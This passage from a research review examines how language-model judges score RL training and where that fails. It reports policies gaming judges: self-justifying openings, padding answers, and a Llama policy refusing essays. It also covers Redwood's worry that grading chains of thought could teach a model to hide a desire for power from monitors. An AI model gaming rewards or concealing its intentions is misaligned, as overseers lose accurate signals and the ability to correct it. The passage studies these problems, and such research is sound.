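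Whether such errors matter depends on whether the policy can predict them. Let $f_+$ be the chance that the judge credits a criterion the response fails, and $f_-$ the chance that it rejects one the response meets. If the errors are random, meeting a criterion raises its average score by

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

For the weak judge, $J$ is about 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. Random errors at these rates would weaken the reward but not reverse it. If $J$ were negative, training would teach the opposite of what the rubric was meant to teach. *Checking the Checkers* suggests that this explains why reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9 in one experiment, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage.

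The policy learns which failures the judge overlooks, so the judge's errors aren't random. Under the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. By then, most of the apparent progress was false, even though the judge's overall error rates had looked tolerable.

A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Here the problem was the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even with stronger judges, RL made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward the presence of something useful, so a model can gain by adding material and loses nothing for a false or irrelevant sentence that no criterion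 covers.

The reference judges in that work were also language models. The researchers checked them against medical and scientific experts on individual criteria, but acknowledge that the reference judges could share weaknesses with the judges under study. The researchers suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had already used some criteria of this kind. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the K2 model compares pairs of its own responses using several rubrics. The core rubrics favor clear, relevant answers, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot wrote others to prevent reward hacking, and these forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is good. Such self-justification was one of the tricks the Llama policy used.

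The same rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics favor a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics closed off one way to get a high score from the judge but created a preference for confident answers, which RL can strengthen.

### Updating the judge or freezing it

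K2's judge also changes during training. SFT on preference data first teaches the model to compare responses. During RL, Moonshot keeps updating the judge using the policy's latest responses to tasks that a verifier can check. These updates are meant to keep the judge's standards in line with what the policy now writes, and to base its more subjective judgments on skills tested against known results.

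Practice on mathematics could well help the judge notice a faulty argument or an unsupported conclusion, but it is less clear why it would help the judge notice flattery or a fabricated policy. Like DeepSeek-V4, K2 judges its own responses, so it may miss its own faults.

Moonshot reports that K2 scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative-writing prompts, but the Llama policy that refused to write essays scored 89.6% on the same benchmark, although the two evaluations may have used different settings. Human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, more than 3,000 blind votes on LMSYS Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena) placed K2 first among open models and fifth overall. The votes measure the result of the whole recipe, so they can't show how much updating the judge contributed.

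*Reward Engine* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach for agents that use tools. It tests a reward against counterexamples before using it, checks each repair against the cases collected so far, and keeps the reward fixed during use. This makes early and late scores comparable, so a widening gap between the reward's scores and an outside judge's is easier to interpret, but the policy can keep exploiting a new weakness until the next revision. An updated judge might correct the weakness sooner, but it could also drift toward whatever the policy has started to write.

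### Whether the judge should see the reasoning

Developers also have to decide which parts of a response the judge sees. DeepSeek let its safety reward model read R1's chain of thought. OpenAI avoids grading the chain of thought because a model penalized for expressing bad intentions there may learn to hide them instead of giving them up.

Developers have found it difficult to reliably keep chains of thought hidden from judges. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that it had accidentally given some of its judges the chains of thought of models in training. This affected 1.5% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

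OpenAI found no measurable effect on the judges' scores, and its measure of how well the models' reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake had probably done little harm, but pointed out that these averages could miss a rare and important change.

Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the judge penalized only those. The judge would then penalize about 15 samples per million, too few to noticeably change the averages. Over a large enough training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire while keeping it. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed this kind of evidence at about 3%.

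Hiding a model's reasoning from the judge doesn't fully protect that reasoning either. Redwood notes that RL on answers alone can also change how a model reasons, and that SFT on an earlier model's outputs may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. So a supervised start can reproduce the problem even if the judge never grades a chain of thought during the later RL.

### What evidence would show robust application

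To show that judge-based RL teaches a model to apply a rule, a developer would have to test the model in situations that differ in kind from the training prompts. People should grade the results, or the test should record what the model actually did, so that success doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. The developer would also need a comparison model trained on the same demonstrations but without the judge's reward. Someone also has to read a sample of the responses, since that is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their scores meant. An automated audit may help too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an auditing agent that had no information about the judge and flagged all six hacked runs it examined.

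None of the published recipes provides all of this. Llama 3 and Tulu 3 can't be used to answer the question, because their final versions weren't trained by RL with a judge's score as the reward. DeepSeek-R1 did well in blind human votes, so its high chat scores probably didn't come mainly from tricks, but jailbreak prompts easily bypassed its safety training. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval 2 score fell during its longer RL run, which is another reason for caution.

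OpenAI's safe-completion experiment provides the best human evidence, because its reviewers compared closely matched models without seeing the policy. But the models differed in their demonstrations as well as their reward, and the test prompts were ordinary safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-6 Astra's hacking exercises tested a less familiar situation by including a planted shortcut. That test measured actions, so the model couldn't pass by giving a persuasive answer, but without a matched model for comparison, the test couldn't show which part of Astra's training produced the result.

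Anthropic's experiments compared versions of one model that went through the same RL. They show that good behavior learned before RL can last through it, but they don't show that the judge's reward itself generalizes.

The clearest evidence that a judge's reward can produce robust behavior comes from the SIGMA experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, which isn't one of the main recipes. The experiment used RL without new demonstrations, and the judge scored only answers to ethical dilemmas, but the training also removed most of the model's unethical actions as an agent. This suggests that a judge's reward can teach more than how to please the judge on familiar prompts, at least for ethical norms the model already knew. Repeating the experiment with an unfamiliar policy, longer training and human graders would show how far the result extends.
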